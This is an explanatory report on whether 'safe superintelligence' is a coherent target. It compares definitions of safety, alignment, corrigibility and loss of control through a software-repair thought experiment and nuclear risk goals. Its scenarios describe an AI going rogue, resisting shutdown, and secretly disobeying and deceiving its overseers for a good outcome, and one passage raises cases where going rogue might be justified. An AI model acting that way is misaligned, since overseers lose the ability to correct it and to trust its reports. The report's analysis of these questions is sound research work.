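# Whether "Safe" Superintelligence Is a Coherent Target

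## Background: superintelligence, safety and what makes a target coherent

Companies, campaigners and governments have made safe superintelligence a goal for the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The term roughly means a machine that thinks far better than people do and does them no serious harm. A company founded in 2024 took the goal as its name. A campaign launched in 2025 calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. In September 2026, the leaders of six technology firms signed a commitment at the White House to develop superintelligence safely. None of them has yet specified what would make a system count as safe.

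### Capability, alignment and control

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually every domain of interest. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. The definition covers only performance, and leaves open what the system is made of, whether it has experiences, and what, if anything, it wants. In this report, superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all domains of thought. This narrows Bostrom's definition to AI and explicitly sets the bar at the best humans.

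Capability means what a system can bring about if someone directs it to, whether or not it is willing. A locksmith can open most of the front doors in his street. His neighbours feel safe because he has no wish to burgle them and because there are police, but his honesty does not make him any worse at opening locks. Similarly, when a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, the refusal shows what the model will do when someone asks in those words. It is weak evidence about what the model can do, since someone may get the same knowledge out of it by rewording the request, training it further or using a stolen copy.

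Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what a stated person or group intends or values. The person or group has to be stated because a system can match its owner's intentions perfectly and still be dangerous to everyone else. Control is the ability of a system's overseers to find out what it is doing and to correct or stop it, whatever it aims at. Researchers call a system corrigible if it is disposed to let its overseers do this.

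A system can have either alignment or control without the other. A well-aligned system that nobody could switch off would serve its overseers as long as its aims stayed good, and a badly aligned system under firm control would do little damage as long as its overseers stayed alert. Neither property removes any of the system's capabilities. "Safe" might therefore describe what a system is willing to do, what its overseers can prevent, or what anyone could get it to do, and rival definitions of safety differ largely in which of these they mean.

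### Who has promised it, and in what words

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. On its website, the company says it has "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. Its founders want to make their systems more capable as quickly as they can, provided that "our safety always remains ahead". Checking whether safety is ahead of capability would require measuring both on a common scale, and the founders do not offer such a scale.

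In an interview with Bloomberg that month, Sutskever said he meant safe in the sense of nuclear safety, as opposed to "trust and safety", the name internet companies give to the departments that deal with abuse, fraud and offensive posts. He added that such a system should, at the most basic level, not harm humanity on a large scale. The comparison makes clear that he had disasters in mind rather than rude answers, but it is less clear about what might cause them. People in the nuclear industry use "safety" mainly for the prevention of accidents. They treat theft and sabotage as a matter of "security", and the diversion of material into weapons as a matter of "safeguards". If the comparison is taken literally, a superintelligence could be as safe as a well-run reactor and a thief or a government could still use it for their own purposes. Sutskever may well have meant to cover such cases too.

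Campaigners have also made safety a condition for lifting a proposed ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* contains the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute published in October 2025. The institute is a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would end only once the public strongly supported the project and scientists broadly agreed that developers would carry it out "safely and controllably".

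The statement's preamble, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes the AI to be banned as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition. Mowshowitz reports that in the campaign's own polling, 64% agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo.

Of the two conditions, public buy-in is the political one, so under the Statement even a system that every expert trusted would stay banned if the public did not want it. The scientific condition depends on what experts believe about a future project, and it leaves them to decide what "safely" means. The drafters wrote "safely and controllably", so they presumably did not think either word covered the other. One scientist might sign out of worry about a machine that escapes its makers, and another out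 of worry about makers who use an obedient machine to rule. The two could then disagree over whether the condition had been met.

The White House accord is the most official of these promises. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 together with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The signatories want every company that trains and deploys the most advanced models to have controls ensuring that "their technology behaves as intended", in four layers:

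- internal controls that monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of models around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

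The drafters distinguished capability from alignment, which many public statements about AI fail to do. They came closest to defining safety with the phrase "as intended", but the intention appears to be the company's. A system designed by its makers to break into a rival's network would be behaving as intended when it broke in. *Trump's AI Accord* (2026), a commentary in the National Law Review, notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, names no auditors and sets no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test.

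Some of those gaps now have deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, a new federal task force began work in October and told AI laboratories to report incidents. Its members met the accord's signatories on December 3. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later, by January 31, 2027.

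The missing definition could also matter in court, where judges may end up deciding what "as intended" means. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that regulators and private parties might bring actions for deceptive practices against signatories who fall short of their commitments, and that voluntary standards can come to shape what counts as reasonable care.

The noun "superintelligence" has become less definite too. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". For now the new term keeps the old legal meaning, which the law firm Wiley Rein summarises in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. That includes a service that suggests films,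 which is plainly not what Bostrom or the campaigners meant. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition to the president. Arnold & Porter point out that he need not publish it, and by early December no text seems to have appeared.

### Four conditions for a coherent target

The phrase "safe superintelligence" is not enough to guide someone trying to build it or to judge a company's claim to have done so. Here, a target counts as coherent if it meets four conditions. These are a working test devised for this report, and other writers might reasonably choose different ones.

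A coherent target must be **consistent**, meaning that its parts do not contradict one another. For example, a school cannot get every pupil to score above the school's average, however good the teaching is.

**Attainable.** People must be able to build a superintelligent system that meets the target. Suppose a car maker promises a car that can never injure anyone. The idea is consistent, but the only car that meets it is one that never leaves the garage, so buyers could not drive it. Similarly, a system so restricted that it is no longer superintelligent does not show that *safe superintelligence* is attainable.

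A target must be **checkable in time**, meaning that people can find out whether a system meets it before they have to rely on the answer. For example, a roofer who opened for business last spring may honestly guarantee a roof for fifty years, and the roof may last that long, but the customer has to decide this week, before anyone can tell whether it will.

The target must be **lasting**, meaning it is still met after people start using the system and rivals respond to it. If a radio station tells all its listeners that a road has no traffic, the report will soon be wrong because many of them will take that road.

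The remedies also differ. We have to rewrite an inconsistent target, but we can postpone or slightly lower one that is merely out of reach. If we can't check whether a target has been met, better tests may solve the problem. If the result wouldn't last, the remedy usually requires other people's cooperation, which no engineer can build into a machine. Unlike consistency, which a target either has or lacks, the other conditions come in degrees, so we have to specify how sure a check must make us and how many years the result must hold.

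Strictly speaking, only the first of these conditions concerns coherence, and the rest concern feasibility. But applying all of them seems closer to what the people who signed the Statement or the accord want. Safety could be defined consistently as a property that a system has on the day of its release, with everything afterwards left to governments. The signatories were asking for safety that lasts beyond that day, though, and a government that adopted the narrower target could meet it and still suffer the disaster it had feared.

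### A repair job in a country with rivals

The conditions are easier to apply to a specific case, such as a government that uses a superintelligent system to find and repair flaws in software. The country's hospitals, banks and power stations run on code, most of which contains mistakes that would let an outsider in. The job is useful, peaceful and realistic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 2026 order in which Trump told agencies to harden federal infrastructure against attacks that use AI. The order presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

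The system would read the code and pick out a mistake that looks dangerous. To check that the danger is real, it would write a small program that uses the mistake to break in. It would then write and test a repair, which the engineers who run the hospitals and power stations would install on their own schedule. Days or months may pass between the discovery and the last installation, and during that time anyone who knows about the flaw can use it to break in. Much of the same software runs in other countries, including unfriendly ones.

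A system that repairs what its operators ask it to repair, reports everything it finds and shuts down on request is behaving as intended by the standard of the accord. But its list of unrepaired flaws also shows where networks can be broken into, and an official could copy the list, or a minister could order the repairs to wait, without the system disobeying anyone. A rival government that sees the country's networks become harder to enter may suspect that its own have become easier to enter, and it cannot easily verify that the system is only doing repairs. It therefore has reason to build a similar system, perhaps in a hurry. Trump expressed this competitive mood on the day he signed the accord, saying "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, 2026).

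Whether this system is "safe" depends on what the person asking fears. The worst fear is catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, or the permanent loss of humanity's say over its future. Not everyone accepts the second part of that definition. Someone who counts only deaths could regard a comfortable world under permanent machine rule as safe, but someone who values self-government would disagree.

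Three claims, if they all held, would make a strong case that safe superintelligence is not a coherent target at all.

- *Useful capabilities can always be exploited.* Exploitation means using a capability for gain at others' expense, whether by crime, by force or by lawful competition. If a system that can repair any software can also help somebody break into it, then good behaviour on the system's part does not make its capability harmless.
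- *Advantages grow.* The country with the better repair system is more secure and can put the gains into a better system still. If nothing interrupts the process, it ends in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to dominate all others.
- *Only unnoticed rule avoids catastrophe.* If people will exploit whatever they can, and the winner's lead keeps growing, then perhaps the only remedy is for machines to steer human decisions while people believe that they decide for themselves. For anyone who counts the loss of humanity's say as a catastrophe, that remedy would itself be the thing it was supposed to prevent.

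## Choosing what "safe" is to mean

Whether any of those three claims rules out safe superintelligence as a target depends on what "safe" means. Suppose an engineer tells her minister that the repair system is safe. She may mean that it obeys her, that her team can run it without accidents, or that the country will come to no harm while it runs. An obedient system can still have accidents, and a government may start a war even if the team running its system never has one. If the minister misunderstands which meaning the engineer intends, he will worry about the wrong risk or fail to worry at all.

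### Definitions that describe the system

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) offers the most general definition. Let D be the set of possible states of the world that a system A desires, and let s(t) be the state of the world at time t. A is safe if s(t) is in D at every t. A catastrophe for A is a state from which the world cannot return to D.

A "system" in this definition is any non-empty part of the universe, so A can be a patient, a hospital, a country or the AI itself. Anyone who uses the definition has to say for whom the machine is supposed to be safe. If A is the repair system, it is "safe" when it gets everything it wants, whatever happens to the patients. Someone who wants to protect the patients has to choose them as A. If A is the government, D contains the states in which the hospitals run and foreign spies cannot enter their networks, but if A is the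 rival government, D may contain only states in which its spies can enter. When two such sets have no state in common, no machine can keep both governments safe.

The definition also makes safety depend on people's wishes, which can change. A hospital manager who stops minding small thefts of data becomes safer even if the hospital's security hasn't improved. Brcic and Yampolskiy note in their discussion of alignment that people's short-term and long-term values are inconsistent, and someone with inconsistent wishes may have no definite set D. For example, the minister may want every flaw closed this week but no hospital computer switched off this year.

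A more familiar definition replaces the set of states with a person's intentions. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2018 that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This concerns only the system's aim, and a system with the right aim may still install a faulty repair and black out a city. "What the operator wants" is also vague. Brcic and Yampolskiy distinguish four kinds of control, which differ in how far the system goes beyond the operator's words. Suppose an official types "close every hole in the hospital's network":

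- Under *explicit* control, the system takes the words literally. It might disconnect the hospital, since a network with no connections has no holes.
- Under *implicit* control, it applies some common sense to the words and keeps the hospital online.
- Under *aligned* control, it also infers the intention behind the request. It might work out that the official is worried about patients' records, and start there.
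- Under *delegated* control, it decides for itself what would be best for the official in the long run. It might repair the ministry's computers first, having concluded that they matter more to him than he realises.

As the system goes further beyond the official's words, a badly worded request harms him less, but he also has less say in what happens. The White House accord's phrase "behaves as intended" would fit explicit, implicit and aligned control, and it would also fit delegated control if the official had agreed to it.

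Overseers who doubt that they have got a system's aims right may care more about being able to change them. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible repair system would stop when the engineers told it to, even halfway through an urgent repair, and it would not hide a copy of itself or mislead them about what it had done. But corrigibility guarantees nothing about how the system behaves before the engineers intervene, and it could do a lot of damage in that time.

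Anthropic uses "safe" in roughly this sense in the constitution it published in January 2026, which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its AI model, Claude. There, being "broadly safe" means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude may still refuse a task it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or escape from them. A repair system built on these lines could decline to leave a flaw open for the ministry's spies, but it could not secretly close the flaw after the minister had told it to wait. Anthropic generally ranks safety in this sense above Claude's own ethical judgement, because training might have given the model bad values without anyone noticing. Somebody still has to decide what counts as "appropriate" oversight, including whether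 a minister who ignores a court order is still an appropriate overseer.

The most demanding test of the system alone is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki entry, *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. He asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome at will. The AI passes if it would stay aligned, cause no catastrophe, or fail safely, for example by pausing to ask its users. If the designers can predict that it would act destructively, they should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the AI will never have such power. Yudkowsky compares it to a flaw that would make a rocket's engines explode whenever four planets lined up. Even if the planets would not line up again for a century, NASA's engineers would conclude that they had handled some general case wrongly and look for the mistake.

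Yudkowsky would therefore have the system detect its own new capabilities and wait for someone to approve their use. Many plans instead depend on engineers noticing that the system has become more powerful and pressing a pause button, which works only if its power grows slowly enough for them to react. He also prefers a list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones, because a newly discovered option will be on neither list and only a system restricted to permitted plans will leave it alone. He accepts cages and alarms as a second line of defence.

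The test is what the repair system would do if it had every password in the world. It would pass if it kept to the repairs its operators had asked for, or if it stopped and reported that something odd had happened. It would fail if it had been honest about the flaws it found only because engineers were reading its logs. A perfectly obedient system might fail too, because a bad minister could order it to cause a catastrophe.

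The rocket comparison makes the test look somewhat easier to apply than it is. NASA's engineers write their code and can read it, whereas AI developers train their models, and nobody can yet inspect a trained model and tell what it would do with unlimited power. Joe Carlsmith's standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* is also less demanding in principle. He thinks limits on what a superintelligence can do probably help keep it safe, alongside its motives. He needs the system to choose to help given the options it really has, not every option one can imagine. The disagreement depends on whether engineers can reliably restrict the options of something much cleverer than they are. If they can, a system that would misbehave with unlimited power may never get that power, but otherwise its real situation would be close to the one Yudkowsky's test describes.

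### Definitions that describe how people use the system

Engineers who build cars or chemical plants rarely call a machine safe without saying how people will use it. In a paper on safety-critical systems, Menon and Vidalis, like the nuclear industry, classify accidental failures as safety problems and malicious attacks as security problems. If safety covers only accidents, the repair system would be safe if it caused no unintended harm in stated conditions. The theft of its list of unrepaired flaws would then be a security failure, and the engineers responsible for safety would still have done their job.

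Safety and computer security use different methods and different criteria for accepting risk. Menon and Vidalis mention that redundancy, a central principle in safety, does not carry over well to computer security. A second copy of the repair system, kept in another city, would protect the hospitals if the first broke down, but it would also give a thief a second place to steal the list from.

Some accounts of safety include wrongdoing. In Chinese the same word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes clearer terminology for engineers. The paper associates safety with whether a system will harm its environment. It lists foreseeable misuse among the usual sources of such harm, along with breakdowns, operating errors and inadequate functions. It cites ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that covers unreasonable risks arising when nothing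 has failed. Anyone who knows a little about espionage can foresee that an official might copy the list of flaws, so on this broader account the repair system isn't safe until something stops him or makes the list useless to him.

The word "foreseeable" matters here because, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Safe Design*, nobody can predict all the future uses and misuses of a product. He asks how a designer can be responsible for events she has no means of foreseeing. This is a small problem for a kettle, because people do few things with kettles. A superintelligent system would by definition be good at nearly every kind of thinking, so nobody could list all its uses. A developer could promise safety under narrow, stated conditions, but the promise would cover only a small part of what people wanted the system for.

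Risk engineers define safety in a way that does not depend on foreseeing everything. ISO Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines it as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026) records that the standard for electronic safety systems uses freedom from "unacceptable" risk, and the main standard for cars uses the absence of "unreasonable" risk, with the same intent. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A repair system that might take a hospital offline for a minute once in ten years could therefore count as safe, though presumably not if it might do so every week.

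Each of these adjectives implies that someone tolerates the risk. A patient on a ventilator, the hospital's finance director and a foreign government may tolerate different risks from the same repair. *Managing Inherent Risk* warns that a technical measure of risk can't capture how individuals and societies perceive it, and that the criteria for accepting risk may be unclear or unsuited to the kind of risk under analysis. Niklas Möller goes further in his doctoral thesis, *Thick Concepts in Practice*, arguing that risk and safety can't be reduced to probability and harm because they also involve how uncertain our knowledge is and how a risk is distributed among people. Suppose two repair systems have the same estimated chance of a serious accident, but one has run for ten years and the other is a week old. Most hospital managers would call the older one safer, which is consistent with Möller's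 account because its estimate is less uncertain.

People outside engineering often take "safe" to mean something stronger than engineers do. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), a study of the rules for self-driving cars, distinguishes relative safety, which allows a low enough risk, from absolute safety, which allows none. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition, not being in danger or at risk, is closer to the absolute sense. The paper warns that regulation written with absolute safety in mind could leave developers unsure of their legal position, or keep self-driving cars off the road altogether. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends telling people openly what risk remains, so that they don't expect zero risk.

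This advice is sensible for cars, where an accident kills a few people and the makers learn from it, but less clearly so for a risk of catastrophe. Drivers accept the risk each time they get into a car, and they can sell the car if they change their minds. Nobody has a comparable way to accept or decline a small chance that everyone dies. A relative notion of safety may still be the only usable one, but then whoever chooses the threshold is deciding for a great many people who have never heard of it.

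### Definitions that describe the world

Carlsmith defines "Safety", which he capitalizes, by what happens to humanity. It means avoiding a loss of control. An AI "goes rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from its computers. Control is lost if AIs go rogue on such a scale, and people fail so badly to correct them, that rogue AIs hold more power than anyone else on Earth and people have either died or lost their influence. The AIs need not conspire or even get along. Carlsmith observes that humans became the dominant species without any single group of them planning it.

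The clause about intentions excludes much of what most people would fear. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to do so, it has not gone rogue. An AI general that seizes a neighbour's territory on a dictator's orders has not gone rogue either, although it would if it then refused to hand back the army. Similarly, if the minister orders the repair system to shut down a rival's power stations, the attack is consistent with Carlsmith's Safety. His definition also excludes voluntary transfers of power. If people freely let AIs run their companies, courts and armies, and the AIs never seek power in unintended ways, no one has lost control in his sense, even if the result is bad. Such a transfer could still be permanent, which would be a catastrophe for anyone who thinks humanity's losing its say is one.

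Carlsmith acknowledges that he is using the word narrowly and says that "control" might be a better term. He uses it this way because he thinks writers on alignment have too often confused the problem of stopping AIs from grabbing power with the problem of making things go well once AIs have it. An engineer can work on the first problem without a theory of good government.

Carlsmith pairs Safety with a second goal, "Benefits", meaning access to the main things a superintelligence could do for people, such as curing diseases. Achieving Safety alone is easy for now, since nobody has built a superintelligence. If that continued, he would call it "costly non-failure", and he thinks people should accept it if they must. He calls achieving both goals "victory". Benefits requires only that some humans could use a superintelligence well if they chose to, so the outcome would still count as victory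 if a totalitarian regime used one badly. Carlsmith says that his version of success is very far from enough on its own. He is aiming for a stage in which people have safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next.

He also describes five stricter standards and declines to adopt any of them:

- *Safety at all scales* means being able to go on, safely, to the most powerful AI agents that anyone could ever build.
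- *Fully competitive safety* means being able to do this while keeping up with even extremely reckless rivals.
- *Permanent safety* means that no loss of control will ever happen.
- *Near-term safety* means that none will happen for a while, perhaps the first few decades after the first superintelligences.
- *Complete alignment* means that the AIs fully share the values we would hold after ideal reflection.

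Carlsmith thinks humans shouldn't try to work out now how to build the most powerful possible agents, because the first superintelligences could help with that or tell us that they see no safe way to do it. He asks only that safety be competitive enough for the rivals that actually exist. Requiring permanent safety seems to him like trying to control the future too tightly. He also doesn't take for granted the assumptions behind the usual argument for complete alignment, which are that a superintelligence would pursue its goals without limit and resist correction, and that slightly wrong goals would therefore ruin the future.

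Near-term safety is the hardest of the five to give up. Without it, a company could "solve" the problem in Carlsmith's sense while a rogue AI built by somebody else was already spreading. The country could lose its power stations the following month even if the repair system was a complete success. Carlsmith leaves the standard out mainly to keep his essays on technical matters, which is reasonable for essays, but a government can't limit its responsibilities that way. The people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence were surely hoping for at least a few decades of safety.

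In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms of any kind from the development and deployment of AI. Because they are defining a field of research, they don't say what a safe system or a safe world would be. They object when researchers reserve the name "AI safety" for catastrophes that future systems may cause, or treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical arguments and proposals for new laws. They want work on biased algorithms, loss of privacy and misinformation to count as AI safety too, partly because governments listen to people they regard as safety experts.

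This could become a target if we required AI to do no harm at all. The repair system would fail on its first day. It uses a lot of electricity, some programmers lose contracts, and hospital staff forget how to manage without it. Taxonomies of AI harms that Harding and Kirk-Giannini draw on include all three effects, as environmental harm, economic harm, and overreliance on a model. "No harm" therefore can't serve as a pass-or-fail standard. Reducing harm is a good aim, but it doesn't set a level at which a developer could call a system safe.

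Power might be illegitimate even if it harms no one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, though they count research on private concentrations of power as AI safety. These claims are compatible if AI safety covers the harm that powerful people do but not whether they should have that power. If a ministry used the repair system to run every network in the country, kindly and competently but without asking anyone, many people would object even though it would be hard to say whom it had harmed.

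What "safe" means also depends on whose safety counts. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that AIs are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If so, the methods that keep people safe from AIs might amount to confining and altering a large workforce that never agreed to it. He worries that his own research will help with this. Brcic and Yampolskiy's definition allows A to be an AI, so a machine that is safe for its users could be very unsafe for itself.

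### Whether safety is a property of a model at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay called *AI safety is not a model property* that one can't judge a model safe by examining it alone, as the definitions so far have assumed. Someone who asks a model to write a persuasive email may be selling shoes or tricking people into giving up their passwords. The text may be the same in both cases, and the model often can't distinguish the two. They differ in who receives the email and what the sender attaches to it. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that people who want to prevent such misuse should rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email providers' filters.

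The repair system is an even better example. It confirms flaws by using break-in programs, which an engineer at the hospital and a burglar would both need and would request in the same words. Inspecting a program would not show which of them had asked for it.

Roel Dobbe reached a similar view in 2022 from the study of accidents. He draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as emerging from the interaction of machines, operators, managers and rules. Accidents often happen even though every part works as specified. The repair system may deliver correct repairs each morning to a hospital whose only technician works nights, where they sit unused all day while the list of flaws grows. Testing the system on its own would not reveal this problem.

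Some alignment researchers extend the argument from models to methods. If someone finds a better way to make AI do what people want, companies will use it to sell products sooner, and dictators will get AI that obeys them more reliably. Tools for understanding how a model works help its developers make the next one more powerful. An honest system will give truthful answers to someone building a dangerous one. On this view, no technical advance is safe in itself, and researchers who want to help have to think about who will use their results and for what.

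This argument is largely persuasive, but a good reply is that some dispositions are faults wherever the system runs. Yudkowsky holds that if a program is searching for a way to harm people or get around a security measure, its programmers have already made a mistake, even if they expect the search to find nothing. Such a system may do no damage in a locked room, just as a car without brakes does no damage in a garage, but the missing brakes are still a fault in the car.

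It is hard to say which dispositions are bad in every setting, and the list may be short, perhaps little more than a wish to hurt people. Even lying to overseers may not qualify, depending on who they are. Carlsmith considers a model whose developers wrote rules implying that it should lie about its own safety when a terrorist questions it. He also thinks there could be cases in which an AI would be justified in going rogue. A disposition to resist shutdown is dangerous in a hospital but might be welcome in a stolen copy.

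Still, the reply gets stronger as systems become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about models that mostly responded to prompts. People could put filters and guards around such a model because it didn't change its setting. A superintelligent agent could, for example by persuading the guards or rewriting the filters, and then the safety of the setting would depend partly on the agent's dispositions. So the right dispositions are probably necessary for safety but certainly not sufficient. A buyer should want a certificate for the model, but should also ask who will use it.

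### Cases in which the definitions disagree

The repair system can satisfy some of these definitions only by failing others. Suppose the minister tells it to report the most serious flaws to the intelligence service and hold back the repairs for a year. The system obeys and answers every question about what it is doing. It does what its principal intends and remains corrigible, and no AI has gone rogue. Meanwhile, criminals independently find one of the flaws and use it to shut down eleven hospitals. Someone who defines safety as the absence of harm would say the system failed by obeying.

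Now suppose that the system only pretends to comply and secretly installs the repairs. The hospitals stay open, so this outcome is better as measured by harm, and a system that would act as kindly with unlimited power might even pass the omnipotence test. But the system has deceived its overseers and ignored an instruction, which makes it rogue by Carlsmith's definition and breaks the rule in Anthropic's constitution. Engineers who find the hidden repairs can tell that the system lied, but not whether it meant well. They would be right to switch it off, because a system with worse motives might have left the same evidence while waiting for a better opportunity.

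A system that does no harm can still fail to protect people. Its makers might bar it from writing any program that breaks into anything, so that nobody can misuse it in that way. When a hospital uses the system to check its software, it reports thousands of possible flaws but can't confirm which are real, and the engineers give up after the first few hundred. An attacker using a system without that restriction then breaks in. The makers could fairly say that their product had hurt no one, even though it failed to protect the hospital.

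Combining the definitions and ranking them seems a reasonable compromise. Anthropic does something like this when it lets Claude refuse an order but not sabotage it. A repair system designed this way would openly refuse to hold back the repairs, and the minister would have to find a person or another machine to hold them back.

But it protects the hospitals only if the minister can't find a willing substitute. Ranking the definitions removes the contradiction between them by settling in advance who loses when they conflict. If oversight ranks first, the people a bad overseer wants to hurt lose, whereas everyone loses if the system's own judgement ranks first and turns out to be wrong.

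### Whether the concept itself is inconsistent

Conflicts between definitions would matter less if one could pick the best. But Hansson argued in a 2012 paper in *Safety Science* that the concept of safety is inherently inconsistent. If that holds for every use of the word, "safe superintelligence" fails the first condition for a coherent target.

Ordinary speech partly supports the charge. People say that something is safe only if it carries no risk. They also call the bridge they drive over each morning safe, and if asked they will admit that any bridge might collapse. These three beliefs can't all be true. Engineers give up the first and call the bridge safe if the risk is low enough. For superintelligence, the absolute notion would be hopeless anyway, since Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from results in logic that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of security.

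The relative notion of safety can seem contradictory unless the government says whether its limit on risk applies to each repair or to the whole programme. Suppose that it tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from each repair, and that the system makes a million repairs. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, so the programme as a whole is unsafe even though every repair is safe.

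The conflict between the two governments disappears in the same way. A system can be safe for one and unsafe for the other without contradiction, just as a shop can be nearby for one person and far away for another. So the charge of inconsistency seems to apply to the bare phrase "safe superintelligence", and to any announcement that the public can take to mean "no risk" when its writers mean "acceptable risk". It does not apply to a definition that says who is safe, from what, in whose hands, for how long and at what level of risk.

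For the repair system, such a definition might require that, for ten years, the system not cause or enable the loss of power or hospital care for more than a stated number of people in any country, even if officials misuse it or thieves copy it. The probability of failure over that period would have to be below a stated limit. This definition is consistent but may well be impossible to meet. A developer could make it easier to meet by excluding theft or other countries, and readers could at least see what she had excluded.

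The table compares the main definitions of "safe" on the first two conditions for a coherent target. A definition is "attainable" only if a system could meet it while still being superintelligent, so not building superintelligence doesn't count.

| What "safe" means | Consistent? | Attainable? |
|---|---|---|
| The world stays within the states that a stated party desires | Yes, if that party's wishes are consistent; no, for parties whose wishes exclude one another | Not as an absolute guarantee; otherwise it depends on how much the party desires |
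| The system tries to do what its principal intends | Yes, for one principal with consistent intentions | Unknown |
| The system is corrigible | Yes, once it is clear whose corrections count | Unknown; most goals give a system some reason to resist |
| The system would cause no catastrophe even if it were omnipotent | Yes | Unknown; pausing counts as a pass, which helps |
| No unintended harm in stated conditions | Yes | Plausible for narrow conditions, doubtful for general use |
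| No unacceptable risk | Yes, once someone says who accepts the risk and what the limit covers | Depends on the limit; zero is out of reach |
| No loss of control to rogue AIs | Yes, apart from unclear cases of what people "intended" | Unknown |
| No loss of control, ever | Yes | Doubtful, since it depends on every future developer |
| No harm from AI of any kind | Doubtful, since preventing one person's harm can cause another's | No |

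## Setting a tolerable risk and showing that it is met

A definition that specifies who is safe, from what and for how long still needs a limit on the risk. A limit of zero would rule out every option. Even refusing to run the repair system carries risk, because the flaws would stay in the hospitals' software and criminals may find them first. The government therefore has to decide how much risk it will accept from the system, and its engineers have to show that the risk is below that level.

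### How nuclear regulators set a limit

Sutskever's comparison with nuclear safety is useful here because nuclear regulators have had to answer the same question. In 1954 the US Congress required "adequate protection" of the public's health and safety and left the regulator to decide what that meant. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes what followed. For about two decades, officials judged reactors safe without saying how much risk they were accepting. They had no way to calculate it until a 1975 study provided one. In the meantime, they made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection.

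After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to state its aims more clearly, and in 1986 the NRC published two goals. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. The NRC also put numbers on these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. If that person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in some other accident this year, the reactor may add at most a 1 in 2 million chance of a quick death. A similar rule covers deaths from cancer.

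A better-known benchmark is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (Callan, 1997), a paper by the NRC's executive director for operations, records that the commissioners approved this figure in June 1990 as a benchmark for preventing accidents. They intended the safety goals to define "how safe is safe enough". The NRC originally meant the benchmark for judging regulations rather than individual plants, and it is neither a law nor a definition of adequate protection. According to a later NRC paper, the commissioners decided in 2000 not to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right.

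About 440 power reactors operate worldwide. Other countries set their own goals, but if every reactor exactly met the American benchmark, there would be 440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 cases of severe core damage a year, or one every 23 years on average. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9999^17,600, or about 83%. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, used similar reasoning when it proposed the figure in 1981. It wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen about once every several decades across all the reactors it expected.

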